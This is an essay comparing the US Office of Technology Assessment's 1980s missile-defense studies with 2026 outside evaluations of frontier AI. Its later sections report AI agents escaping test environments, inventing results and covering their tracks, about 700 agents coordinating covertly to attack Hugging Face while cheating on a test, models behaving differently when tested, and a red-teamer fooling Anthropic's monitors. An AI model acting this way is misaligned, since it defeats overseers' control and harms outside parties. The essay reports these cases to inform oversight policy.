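In September 1984, OTA analyst Michael Callaham asked the CIA to formally review two paragraphs for an unclassified paper on anti-satellite weapons. They quoted a 1979 *Scientific American* article by Congressman Les Aspin and a Defense Department official's testimony in an open hearing. In the CIA's *Letter to Michael B. Callaham (Sanitized)* (1984), an official replied that one sentence should be classified secret and closed to foreign nationals. That sentence was Aspin's statement that American satellites could in theory take a clear picture of an object a foot across from 100 miles up.

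The CIA may have worried, with some reason, that readers would treat the figure as confirmed if it appeared in a government report rather than a magazine. But the sentence had been available in libraries for five years, so removing it from OTA's paper would have protected very little.

The CIA was also becoming less willing to share information. Its officers gave OTA two briefings that summer for the new missile defense study, each about two hours long. In November OTA asked for another briefing and six documents, including two National Intelligence Estimates, the joint judgments of the US intelligence agencies. An official wrote in the CIA's *Request from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)* (1984) that the agency had no fixed rules for such requests, and that if it refused it should have "a respectable rationale." In December a colleague suggested refusing on the grounds of "tightened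 security," but acknowledged that OTA's staff had apparently been able to read CIA material for their MX study in 1980. Briggs then told OTA in *Letter to Peter Sharfman from Charles A. Briggs* (1984) that the CIA could give no more help at that time.

The law required executive agencies to supply OTA with information, but the CIA believed it could refuse. Its officials were worried about the sensitivity of the estimates, and its analysts did not want to spend more time on briefings. The files do not show that the quarrel over Carter's paper caused the refusal.

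### The three missing chapters

OTA's next major dispute over secrecy concerned its 1988 study of SDI. The agency delivered the classified version to Congress at the end of August 1987 and then had to agree with the Defense Department on what the public could read. OTA complained in the preface that the wheels of bureaucracy turned very slowly, "when they turned at all."

SDIO, the office developing the defense, helped break the deadlock. From late November until the end of March, its staff worked with OTA to revise the entire report, and both offices eventually agreed that none of the revised text was secret. The Defense Department accepted the first nine chapters but withheld the last three, which covered attacks on the defense's own satellites and countermeasures such as decoys. OTA printed the three chapters' tables of contents at the back of the book and summarized their conclusions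 at the front. The withheld chapters fill eight pages of the published volume, compared with 30 for the chapter on software.

As a result, readers had some of OTA's most important judgments without the analysis behind them. For example, OTA concluded that nuclear weapons launched from the ground at American satellites would pose a significant threat to all three phases of SDI, particularly the first two. The Soviet Union could have many such weapons by the mid-1990s. SDIO answered that adequate protective measures could meet the threat. The public could read both statements but could not tell which was better supported.

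The argument over satellite numbers had shown that critics can find mistakes much more easily when the analysis is published along with the conclusion. In March 1984 the Union of Concerned Scientists published an analysis estimating that a laser defense would need 2,400 satellites. Jastrow's article describes how he tested this figure with a map of the northern hemisphere and a rotating sheet of celluloid, and found that about 200 would be enough. The group later reduced its estimate to 800 and then to 300.

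OTA believed that withholding the chapters kept nothing from potential enemies and that it "stifles rational public debate." But the Defense Department had a plausible case for secrecy. Even a general discussion can help an opponent by showing which attacks American experts fear most, and officials may be unable to explain why a passage is dangerous without revealing the information they want to protect.

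The best evidence for OTA's side is that SDIO agreed the revised chapters were fit to publish, even though it knew the system's weaknesses better than almost anyone and had an interest in hiding them. Carter had also discussed countermeasures at length in his unclassified paper four years earlier. OTA had based its account of possible Soviet responses on outside experts' views and had not sought the intelligence agencies' official judgments. OTA had the stronger argument, although people without clearances could not settle the matter because they could not compare the missing chapters with what was already public.

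Outsiders had other reasons to suspect that politics influenced these decisions. According to a press profile of SDIO's director, held by the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library (2025), most of what the public knew about SDI came from a decision to lift the Pentagon's usual secrecy about weapons research. This left officials free to publicize the program's promise while the department withheld a discussion of its weaknesses. In April 1987, several physicists accused Weinberger of holding up another critical study for political reasons (Yoo, *Weinberger's Office Delays SDI Report*, *Harvard Crimson*). Neither episode proves that the department had a political motive for withholding OTA's chapters.

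Despite the censorship, the report made the front page of the *Washington Post*, as Shuger noted in *How to revolutionize Washington with 140 people*. Weinberger's successor, Frank Carlucci, rejected it on television, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). The newspaper's summary of the study, *Panel Says 'Star Wars' Wouldn't Work*, led with the danger of a catastrophic software failure, a striking finding that OTA had been able to explain in full.

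Because of the delay, Congress settled SDI's budget for fiscal year 1988 before the public could read any of the report. OTA had delivered the classified version a month before that fiscal year began.

### METR's agreement with four AI companies

AI companies cannot classify information as a government can, but they can refuse to share it or grant access only to evaluators who agree to keep it secret. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026, is the most detailed recent example of how an evaluator handled this. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and the models' raw reasoning, along with unpublished information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

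It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

METR first wrote a private report for each company. The company then decided which of its unpublished facts METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report. Some of METR's earlier agreements had let companies review and approve its reports before publication. This time they had no right to approve the public report as a whole. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response to their comments.

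| | OTA's 1988 report | METR's 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Who could remove information | The Defense Department | Each company, if the information was its own and unpublished |
| Whether the developer could avoid the assessment | No; Congress had ordered it | Yes; a company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information |
| What readers learned about omissions | The subjects and main conclusions of the missing chapters | Only omissions that METR considered highly relevant to its conclusions |

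A company could leave silently, and because the private reports came first, it could have read METR's findings about its own systems before deciding. This would cause serious bias if companies with worse results were more likely to leave. Four companies stayed to the end, but the agreement did not entitle readers to know whether a fifth had started.

The rule on omissions also required readers to trust METR's judgment. METR stated that, except where noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. It added that the companies had removed a number of interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had not marked every one. OTA's readers in 1988 were missing far more material, but they had a better idea of what had been removed.

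METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies, and it acknowledged that this was one reason it offered the silent exit and challenged relatively few redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so customers and legislators could not easily learn whose safeguards were weakest. METR stood by its conclusions but said it had not designed the pilot to provide "robust accountability." A reader commented under METR's summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

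METR did publish some unflattering findings. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes, so METR thought current models would find the same thing very hard. The progress report, written for METR's supporters, calls the whole project the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic AI risks so far. That may be true, but readers need the list of limits in the public summary to judge how far to trust the conclusions.

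### Rules that could protect both sides

Warner proposed that OTA ask an agency for comments whenever a paper relied on that agency's information, and print them as an appendix, as GAO did. This was a good idea, because readers in 1984 could have seen the Los Alamos calculation beside Carter's, and the Defense Department would have had less reason to demand the paper's withdrawal. An AI company could likewise explain in print why it thinks a test was unfair. The assessor would need to set a deadline, or a company could delay a report by never finishing its comments.

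Warner also wanted each study's advisory panel to be able to veto all or part of a report it considered biased or inaccurate. That would have given executives whose companies hoped to build the system some power over OTA's findings. He separately suggested letting panelists publish dissenting comments, which would have addressed the reasonable part of the concern without silencing anyone.

Giving full reports to a smaller audience is another way to protect secrets. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors share unredacted reports with a company's board and executives, and in some cases with regulators, while the public gets a summary or redacted version. OTA similarly gave Congress the classified SDI study. This works best when the people who get the full report can act on it, as Congress could by changing SDI's budget. A company's board can act too, but it has much the same financial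 interests as the company, so sharing the full report with a regulator is the more important safeguard.

The public version also needs an honest account of what is missing. Anthropic gave public reasons for the material it removed from a 2025 report on whether its models might sabotage its work. METR, which had seen the full text, judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the redactions were justified on balance and that the public version marked them accurately. OTA had no such reviewer in 1988. Someone with a clearance and no stake in SDI could have read the three missing chapters and told the public whether the Defense Department had good grounds for withholding them.

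If the text changes, the reviewer has to keep checking it. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, METR read a revised version of the report that Anthropic had not yet released. METR expected the public text to match it in content and promised to publish a new review if any differences materially affected its opinions. It also published an appendix on how its review had changed between versions.

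Secrecy negotiations also have to move much faster for AI than they did for SDI. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when their underlying assumptions stop being true, which can happen within days or weeks. A seven-month dispute like OTA's could outlast the use of the model under review. One remedy would be to let the assessor publish the undisputed parts on a fixed date, with a list of the passages still under negotiation and the company's reason for objecting to each.

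It is harder to prevent companies from withdrawing quietly. An evaluator could announce the participants at the start so that everyone would notice if one left, but as long as participation is voluntary, a company that fears a bad result can decline to join. Evaluators also have to accept some secrecy to get access at all, as METR and Redwood did when they let OpenAI remove unpublished information from their report on the Hugging Face attack.

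## Whether the assessments were right and what they changed

Ashton Carter judged in 1984 that a near-perfect missile defense was too remote a prospect to guide government policy. More than 40 years later, no country has one. That supports his conclusion, but it is weaker evidence for his reasoning, because the United States gave up the goal partly for political reasons. In 1987, physicists with access to the government's secret research provided a better check on his reasoning.

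### The physicists' study

In April 1987 the American Physical Society published a long study of lasers and particle beams for missile defense. Physicists had accused Defense Secretary Weinberger of holding it up. Nicolaas Bloembergen, a Nobel laureate at Harvard, and Kumar Patel of Bell Laboratories led the study group. Some of its members worked at military laboratories, and SDIO gave the group classified briefings.

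The group concluded that every candidate weapon needed to improve at least a hundredfold in power and beam quality before anyone could seriously consider it for missile defense. The best chemical lasers of the kind Carter had studied produced a little over 200 kilowatts with an acceptable beam. A hundredfold increase would bring them to about 20 megawatts, the power Carter had assumed for each of his hypothetical satellites. The physicists also doubted that satellites could survive an attack, and they expected an opponent to have years to prepare countermeasures while the United States built its defense.

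The physicists thought it would take ten or more years of intensive research to learn whether such weapons could work. The Fletcher team had hoped for an informed decision by about 1990. SDIO called the physicists' conclusions too pessimistic.

The study strongly supports Carter's physics, though it was not completely independent of his work because both relied on data from the same laboratories. It did not cover rocket interceptors or examine the software problem in any depth.

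Some advocates of laser defense had made forecasts that are easier to check. *Reaching for the High Frontier* (Michaud, 1986) describes how Maxwell Hunter, a Lockheed engineer, and three colleagues from other organizations argued to senators in late 1979 that the United States could put chemical laser weapons in orbit during the 1980s with existing technology. The United States never put such weapons in orbit. In 2010 a chemical laser aboard a Boeing 747 destroyed a missile in flight, but the Pentagon ended the program soon afterward, partly because the aircraft would have had to fly too close to enemy launch sites.

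### From SDI to Golden Dome

SDIO had moved lasers to the last of its three phases before OTA published its 1988 report. SDIO then simplified the first phase too, replacing large satellites that would have carried several rockets with Brilliant Pebbles, thousands of small interceptors that would each orbit alone. In January 1991 President George H. W. Bush reduced the goal to stopping an accidental launch or a small attack of up to about 200 warheads. In May 1993 Defense Secretary Les Aspin announced the end of the Star Wars era, renamed SDIO, and gave priority to ground-based defenses.

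The United States therefore missed every date that OTA had called very optimistic. This is only weak evidence of OTA's foresight, because the Soviet Union's breakup in 1991 removed the main reason for building the system quickly.

SDI's supporters turned out to be right about one important technology. Interceptors that destroy a missile by hitting it are now in service in several countries. In 2024 and 2025, Israel and its allies used them, among other weapons, to stop most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at Israel, though some got through. This record fits Carter's distinction between limited and near-perfect defense, because a country can survive a few conventional warheads, but a few nuclear ones would be a catastrophe.

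The United States has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California for use against long-range missiles, mainly to stop an attack by North Korea. They hit their targets in 12 of 21 tests between 1999 and 2023, or 57 percent. If failures were independent, four interceptors fired at one warhead would have a 97 percent chance of stopping it, and the 44 interceptors would be enough for 11 warheads. The chance would be lower if the interceptors shared a fault or a decoy fooled them all.

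President Donald Trump revived the larger ambition in January 2025 with an order for the system now called Golden Dome. In May of that year he said that it would cost about $175 billion, be ready before he left office, and stop close to 100 percent of missiles. Outside estimates vary enormously because they assume different goals:

- The Congressional Budget Office estimated in May 2025 that orbiting interceptors able to stop just one or two missiles from a country like North Korea would cost between $161 billion and $542 billion over 20 years.
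- Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute, a research group in Washington, priced several versions of the whole system later that year. They ranged from $252 billion to $3.6 trillion over 20 years.

A 2025 study by the American Physical Society found that the United States would need more than a thousand interceptors in orbit to stop one fast-burning missile. It would need that many because most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any given moment, which is what Carter's absentee ratio accounts for. If an enemy launched ten missiles at once from the same area, the defense would need about ten times as many interceptors.

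Other parts of the old analysis have held up less well. Rockets are much cheaper than they were in the 1980s, and the Congressional Budget Office found that lower launch costs had cut its earlier cost estimates by roughly 30 to 40 percent. Computers and sensors have also improved beyond what OTA could have counted on. Golden Dome was still under development in 2026, so its supporters may yet prove the skeptics wrong about limited defense, but nobody has shown how it could stop nearly every missile in a large Russian attack.

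### Judgments that nobody could test

OTA's most famous finding was that SDI's software had a significant probability of failing catastrophically in its first battle. No evidence available today shows whether this was right, because nobody finished the software and there was no battle. OTA's warnings about attacks on the defense's satellites are also untested, because the United States never launched those satellites.

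One later accident does show that the danger OTA described was real. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot missile battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to fire at an Iraqi Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer counted time in tenths of a second, but it stored the number one-tenth imprecisely, so each tick added an error of about one ten-millionth of a second. Engineers had expected crews to run the system for only a few hours at a time, but this battery had been running for 100 hours, and the error had grown to a third of a second. A Scud travels more than half a kilometer in that time, so the computer looked for it in the wrong part of the sky.

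Corrected software reached Dhahran the next day. The flaw was the kind of hidden error OTA had in mind. But it disabled one battery, not the whole defense, and one accident isn't enough to estimate how likely a similar failure would have been in SDI.

North Korea's first underground nuclear test, in October 2006, provided a partial check on OTA's work on nuclear testing. Seismometers in many countries detected the explosion even though its yield was less than a kiloton, which is consistent with OTA's view that detecting small explosions is seldom the hard part. But North Korea had announced the test in advance and is not known to have muffled it in a large cavity, so its detection provides little evidence about OTA's more difficult judgment that nobody could hide a test above 10 kilotons.

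### What changed in Congress

OTA's studies affected how people argued about SDI. Senator Larry Pressler, a Republican, used Carter's paper at a press conference to say that there was little or no hope of beam weapons ending the nuclear threat. Warner found that a *New York Times* opinion article cited the paper and that a conference in West Berlin centered on it, and Carl Sagan recommended it to people who wanted to understand Star Wars. Warner had a motive to emphasize the paper's influence, because he was complaining that people had mistaken it for OTA's official view, but others can check these specific uses.

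The full 1985 assessment also gave critics a phrase. io9's *A Key Reason Why U.S. Politicians Don't Understand Science* quotes its conclusion that protecting the whole population was "impossible to achieve" if the Soviet Union was determined to prevent it. Later that year Congress ordered the study that became the 1988 report. Legislators, including some who hoped for a different answer, evidently wanted more of this analysis.

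An effect on funding is much harder to find. Congress gave SDIO 67 percent of its request for fiscal year 1987, before OTA had finished the study. It gave 69 percent for 1988, when members could read only the classified version, and 82 percent for 1989, after the public version came out. The last figure should have been lower if the report had turned Congress against the program, but the administration had asked for less that year, and nobody knows what Congress would have approved without OTA's work.

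The Scientist's *Can The Office Of Technology Assessment Be Privatized?* cites the Star Wars controversy as a rare case in which an OTA report had a clear impact on a congressional decision or a federal program. *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress*, a 1995 press report, credits OTA's studies with "pivotal roles" in legislation on several subjects, including defense against nuclear weapons. These are the opinions of people who followed OTA closely, but the budget figures don't support them.

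Congress made one deployment decision that fits OTA's analysis. The Missile Defense Act of 1991 called for a limited ground-based defense and left Brilliant Pebbles out of the initial system. But legislators had other reasons for this choice. The ABM Treaty was still in force, the Soviet threat was fading, and Iraq had just fired dozens of Scuds at Israel and Saudi Arabia. OTA had helped make the difference between a limited defense and a national shield familiar in Washington, but Congress would probably have passed a similar law without OTA's work.

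### Why Congress closed OTA

Senator Ted Stevens, an Alaska Republican and vice chairman of OTA's board, warned that by taking on such partisan subjects, OTA's director might be "setting the stage for the destruction" of the agency. According to Warner's footnote, Stevens said this at a board meeting on March 22, 1984, the day the board ordered the full missile defense assessment. Carter's paper came out a month later, so Stevens was worried about the subject itself before anyone could accuse OTA of mishandling it.

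Eleven years later Congress ended OTA's funding. There is good evidence that the SDI reports had cost OTA support among Republicans. The Congressional Research Service quotes Senator Jesse Helms as saying in 1988 that OTA had been "obsessed" with proving SDI wrongheaded and dangerous. According to Physics Today, many Republicans saw a partisan slant in OTA's assessments of SDI, especially of the X-ray laser. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House, led the effort to close OTA in 1995, which some people in Washington called "Reagan's Revenge," according to io9.

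The case for other causes is stronger:

- Critics called OTA biased or unnecessary long before SDI. Representative Marjorie Holt quit its board in 1977, complaining that Senator Edward Kennedy dominated the agency. Two years later Senator Jim Sasser, a Democrat, said he had doubts about the need for it.
- Republicans held the Senate from 1981 until January 1987, through the whole dispute over Carter's paper, and OTA survived. Its budget went on growing, and after adjustment for inflation it peaked in 1992, four years after the last SDI report.
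- In the 1995 debate, Representative Ron Packard, who managed the bill, said that OTA duplicated the work of other agencies. He also said that OTA had "done a good job." None of the speeches from that debate that the Congressional Research Service reprints mentions SDI.
- Republican leaders said they wanted to show that they were serious about shrinking the government. Closing one of Congress's own agencies was a visible way to begin.

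Money can't have been the whole reason for closing OTA, which cost only about $22 million a year. Vic Fazio, a Democratic congressman who tried to save it, told The Washington Spectator that its opponents thought getting rid of it was "symbolically important." Some Republicans also tried to save it. Amo Houghton proposed moving most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service on a budget of $15 million, and Henry Hyde, a prominent conservative, supported him. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee, the House adopted a transfer. The committee objected that the merger would harm the research service, and the transfer failed.

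Gingrich gave a broader explanation in 2001, quoted by io9: "We constantly found scientists who thought what they were saying was not correct." He may have been thinking of SDI, but OTA had published hundreds of reports on other subjects.

The new majority in Congress most likely closed OTA in 1995 because it was looking for something to cut and too few of its members supported the agency. The SDI reports were one reason for the lack of support, but they probably weren't enough to close the agency, and it might well have closed without them.

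The old quarrel has done more obvious harm to attempts to bring OTA back. Congress never repealed the 1972 act, so it could reopen the agency by funding it. In 2019 the House voted $6 million to do so, but the final law left the money out. At a House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology hearing that December, Representative Frank Lucas recalled that many Republicans had thought OTA duplicated other agencies and was no longer unbiased (*Experts Needed*, 2020). Physics Today reports that Representative Bill Posey brought up Warner's 1984 paper and its charge that OTA had leaked secrets about SDI.

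Representative Bill Foster, a physicist, drew the opposite lesson at the same hearing. He pointed out that the Pentagon had just canceled a missile defense program worth billions of dollars because of technical failures, and argued that OTA could have warned Congress (Office of Rep. Sean Casten, 2019). Perhaps it could have, but OTA's skepticism about lasers and battle software would not have revealed what was wrong with the canceled program, which was for a new version of the device that steers an interceptor into its target.

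### METR's judgment and the July attack

In May 2026, METR reported that the AI agents in use inside four leading companies in February and March could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very hard to shut down. This main judgment had an early test two months later, when about 700 of OpenAI's agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

The attack matches METR's description in several ways. The agents coordinated without permission on a message board that OpenAI did not know about. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first signs of trouble to discover that its own models were responsible. The agents also obtained credentials for four services besides Hugging Face. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators, notes that by OpenAI's account, agents had been using unauthorized message boards in training since May, and the break-in to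 OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13, the last day the investigation covered.

But OpenAI had started all of these agents as part of a test, and they were mostly trying to get away with cheating on it. METR had been more concerned about agents that set up a lasting operation of their own. Most of the agents in July also ran on a model that METR had not assessed. The attack therefore does not directly prove what METR said about the models of February and March, but it is better evidence for METR's forecast that the problem would grow substantially within months.

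The word "plausibly" also makes METR's judgment hard to disprove. The judgment would not have been wrong if nothing had happened by the end of the year, just as a decade without incident would not have refuted OTA's judgment on software. The report's list of 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions was more telling. The incidents included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts to cover up what the agents had done, and agents did or tried all of these things again in July.

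OpenAI had taken part in METR's study and received a private report on its own systems. The attack happened anyway.

### What the AI companies changed

The best-documented effect of outside reviews is on what companies write. In February 2026 Anthropic argued, based partly on a survey of its own staff, that the risk of its models automating research and causing a catastrophe was very low. METR (2026) found that the sample was too small and the questions too coarse to support much of a conclusion, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no." It also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. Anthropic prepared a revised version in response.

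METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports of the model automating an important field. It had reached a similar conclusion in March about Anthropic's sabotage report. It said then that it would have been less confident if the model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. The reviews improved the published arguments but came too late to affect the decision to release the model.

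Later reviews show how free a company remains to disagree with its reviewers. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an agreement that let Anthropic veto the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published this review 16 weeks after July 15 and had no power to make Anthropic treat the threshold as crossed.

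OpenAI made larger changes, though mostly in response to the attack itself. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced tighter security for the company's research systems and wider monitoring of its models' reasoning, citing the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. The outside investigators published their report eight days later. They may still have influenced the changes, because OpenAI had been talking to them for weeks and its own report on the attack drew partly on their work. But OpenAI did not name their findings as a reason.

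The August measures were not enough. OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company was training its leading models without a live internet connection and could halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Meanwhile, Rein and Kaufman had reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026). OpenAI was changing the system while they tested it, so it may already have been closing some of those gaps.

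Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on September 10 that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation of OpenAI, calling its handling of the test "reckless" and complaining that it had removed important details from its report. He based this on OpenAI's own findings. Three weeks later, METR's president testified at his subcommittee's hearing on attacks by AI agents (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). OTA's staff used to brief Congress in much the same way, but as congressional employees.

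As the technology newsletter Platformer pointed out, nothing required OpenAI to make so much detail public, and it chose to let the outside investigators in. It was also free not to grant the full inquiry that METR had proposed, in which outsiders could have searched the training data for the source of the behavior.

In November OpenAI took a step toward giving outsiders a regular place inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, would examine OpenAI's models, safeguards and monitoring. The rules cover how disputes are settled, conversations with employees, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the right to publish. Brundage and colleagues had called for several of these protections in January. But the program is voluntary, and if OpenAI rejects an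 assessor's findings, the assessor has no equivalent of the congressional committees that could cut SDIO's budget.

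## Where the comparison between missile defense and AI fails

People remember OTA's missile defense studies mostly for doubting that the defenses would work. Doubt was usually the cautious position, because a country that trusts a weak defense may take risks it would otherwise avoid. With AI, the danger can grow when a system works better than expected, so an assessor who doubts AI's capabilities as OTA doubted missile defense could underestimate the risk.

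### Doubting abilities and doubting safeguards

When SDIO claimed that a technology worked, it was also claiming that Americans would be safer. When an AI company claims that its model works well, it may also be describing a danger. For example, a model advertised as excellent at finding flaws in software is also a tool that criminals could use. An assessor who dismisses the advertisement as sales talk will underestimate the risk if the claim is true.

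Forecasters have recently made this kind of mistake more often than the opposite one. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they predicted for the next six months tended to take six to 18 months.

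Todd included his own forecasts, which had been bolder than most:

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that a model completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
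| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median guess was that AI would solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each from a mathematics institute, in about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the prize problems in September 2026. He had given that only a 7 percent chance of happening by the end of 2027.

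Todd traced his early errors to two causes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he had assumed that it would fall partway back to the older, slower trend. He had also misread low scores by expecting them to gain the same number of points each year, when they often grow by multiplication. A score that starts at 2 percent and reaches 4 percent after one year would reach 10 percent after four years if it kept gaining two points a year, but 32 percent if it kept doubling.

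Todd chose which forecasts to score, and 18 months is a short period. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on national output and employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that most of the median forecasts in a different survey were close. Survey respondents expected a FrontierMath score of 40 percent by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7. They predicted more for 2025 than Todd did for 2026, so his claim about "almost everyone" is too strong.

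But the same group's forecast was 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, and hacking is among the abilities that matter most in assessing AI risk. The FrontierMath score also more than doubled in the nine months after the period the group had forecast well.

OTA's method avoids this problem better than its reputation suggests. Carter doubted the American defense but made generous assumptions about the attacker, crediting the Soviet Union with fast-burning engines it had not built. An AI assessor using the same method would doubt a company's safeguards until they had survived serious attempts to break them, and would allow that a model may soon do more than it has shown. But no theory sets a limit on what a model might do, so an assessor who always assumes the worst will sometimes delay a useful and harmless product.

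### Products that people already use

OTA was judging a plan for missile defense, so physicists who disagreed about how many laser satellites the United States would need could only compare calculations. AI models already exist, and more than a billion people use them. Anyone with an account can try to reproduce a failure that someone else reports, and a dispute about whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice can be tested repeatedly, with different prompts.

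Because the public can experiment with AI models, outside criticism of AI depends less on credentials and clearances than criticism of SDI did. But the public can test only the models it has access to, and companies keep their strongest ones for internal use. Almost all the agents in the attack on Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released. Outside researchers can therefore learn a good deal about the models of a few months ago but miss the ones that carry the greatest risk.

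A critical finding is also more disruptive once a product is in use. OTA could offer Congress the option of returning to an earlier kind of missile research, and no household or business would have noticed the change. An assessor who finds a serious fault in a popular AI model may be asking millions of people to give up something they rely on at work.

With AI, the harm may also start before the assessment does. The Federation of American Scientists' *I Want My OTA* (2026), an essay in favor of reviving the office, cites the Hugging Face attack and an intrusion into Australia's national healthcare database. OTA had to imagine how SDI's software might fail, but an AI assessor can read the logs of incidents like these, if the company shares them.

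### Assessments that take longer than the technology

OTA could spend two years on a study because missile defense developed slowly. Even by the 1988 report's very optimistic dates, SDI's first phase was at least seven years away. The physics would not change in the meantime, and Congress would vote on the program's budget several more times before anyone put a weapon in orbit.

Some people still found OTA too slow. Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, complained in 2001 that its reports too often arrived well after Congress had made its decision, according to the Congressional Research Service. *Science, Technology, and Democracy* (Graves and Schuman 2020) puts the average assessment at 18 months, less than the 24 months in OTA's own staff review.

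A study of either length would take far too long to judge a particular AI model. Williams and colleagues tested their method of simulating releases using four OpenAI releases between August 2025 and March 2026, about one every two to three months. At that rate, a company would release seven or eight models during an 18-month study.

The AI abilities under study would also change during an assessment. FrontierMath scores were 2 percent before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024. If OTA had begun a typical 24-month assessment of AI in mathematics that month, it would be publishing the report now, months after the score passed 90 percent.

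An assessor can respond by studying things that change more slowly than models. A company's rules for deciding whether to release a model may last through several generations of models. So may the weaknesses that an AI-assisted attacker would exploit in hospitals and power companies. A long study of these subjects could still be useful when it was published.

Public bodies can also work faster than OTA usually did. The German parliament's technology assessment office published a study of generative AI about six months after ChatGPT launched, according to Transformer's *How to fill Congress's AI knowledge gap*. In the United States, GAO writes short explainers called Spotlights. *Bring back the OTA* (Duffany, 2025) mentions a two-page Spotlight on AI agents from September 2025. Two pages are enough to explain to a legislator what an agent is, but not to work through an argument in enough detail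 for opponents to attack it, as OTA did in its chapter on software.

### What happens if Congress does nothing

SDI needed new money every year, so legislators who had doubts after reading OTA's report could approve less than SDIO had asked for, or stop the program by approving nothing, without having to agree on a new policy.

AI companies get their money from customers and investors. By July 2026, the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was running at about 27 times SDI's appropriation for 1989, before adjusting for inflation. To restrict these companies, Congress has to pass a law, which normally needs a majority in both houses and the president's signature, so they can carry on while Congress is divided or undecided.

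An equally good assessment of AI can therefore have much less effect. Doubts about SDI helped the case for spending less, even when nobody could prove them right. Doubts about an AI model have to be strong enough to support new legislation or to persuade someone who can act sooner, such as a state government, an insurer or the company's own board. Laws that require audits reduce this difference a little, because they settle in advance that an assessment will take place.

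Companies can also spend heavily to influence the laws. Transformer reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google spent $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Meta and Google lobby on many subjects besides AI, but Meta's total alone was more than OTA's largest annual budget, not adjusted for inflation. Congressional staff who lack their own technical help often learn about AI from briefings the companies sponsor. Senator Bartlett described a similar problem in 1963, but the experts with a stake in the answer now work for private firms.

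### An opponent inside the system

Soviet engineers could have designed countermeasures against SDI, but they could not alter the evidence that OTA used to judge it. A laser beam spreads by the same angle whether or not anyone measures it. AI evaluators also face outside opponents, such as criminals trying to get around a safeguard, but the model itself may also recognize a test and behave differently during it, which can make the results misleading.

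OTA's study of nuclear testing is a closer precedent for the problem of concealment than its work on missile defense, because a country could try to hide a test by muffling the explosion. But OTA knew roughly what the Soviet government might gain by cheating and how hard it would be to dig a large enough cavity. An evaluator often does not know whether a model has any consistent aim, or how hard concealment would be for it. Carter's comparison of what each side would have to spend also has no obvious counterpart in AI evaluation.

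AI evaluators have one advantage over missile defense analysts, who could not experiment on a Soviet commander. A developer can run copies of a model through the same scenario many times with small changes and read the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning may be incomplete. The developer can also retrain the model or shut it down. An outside assessor needs the developer's cooperation to use most of these methods, so an assessor who is more suspicious of the model has to rely more on the developer.

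### Assessing a technology and evaluating a model

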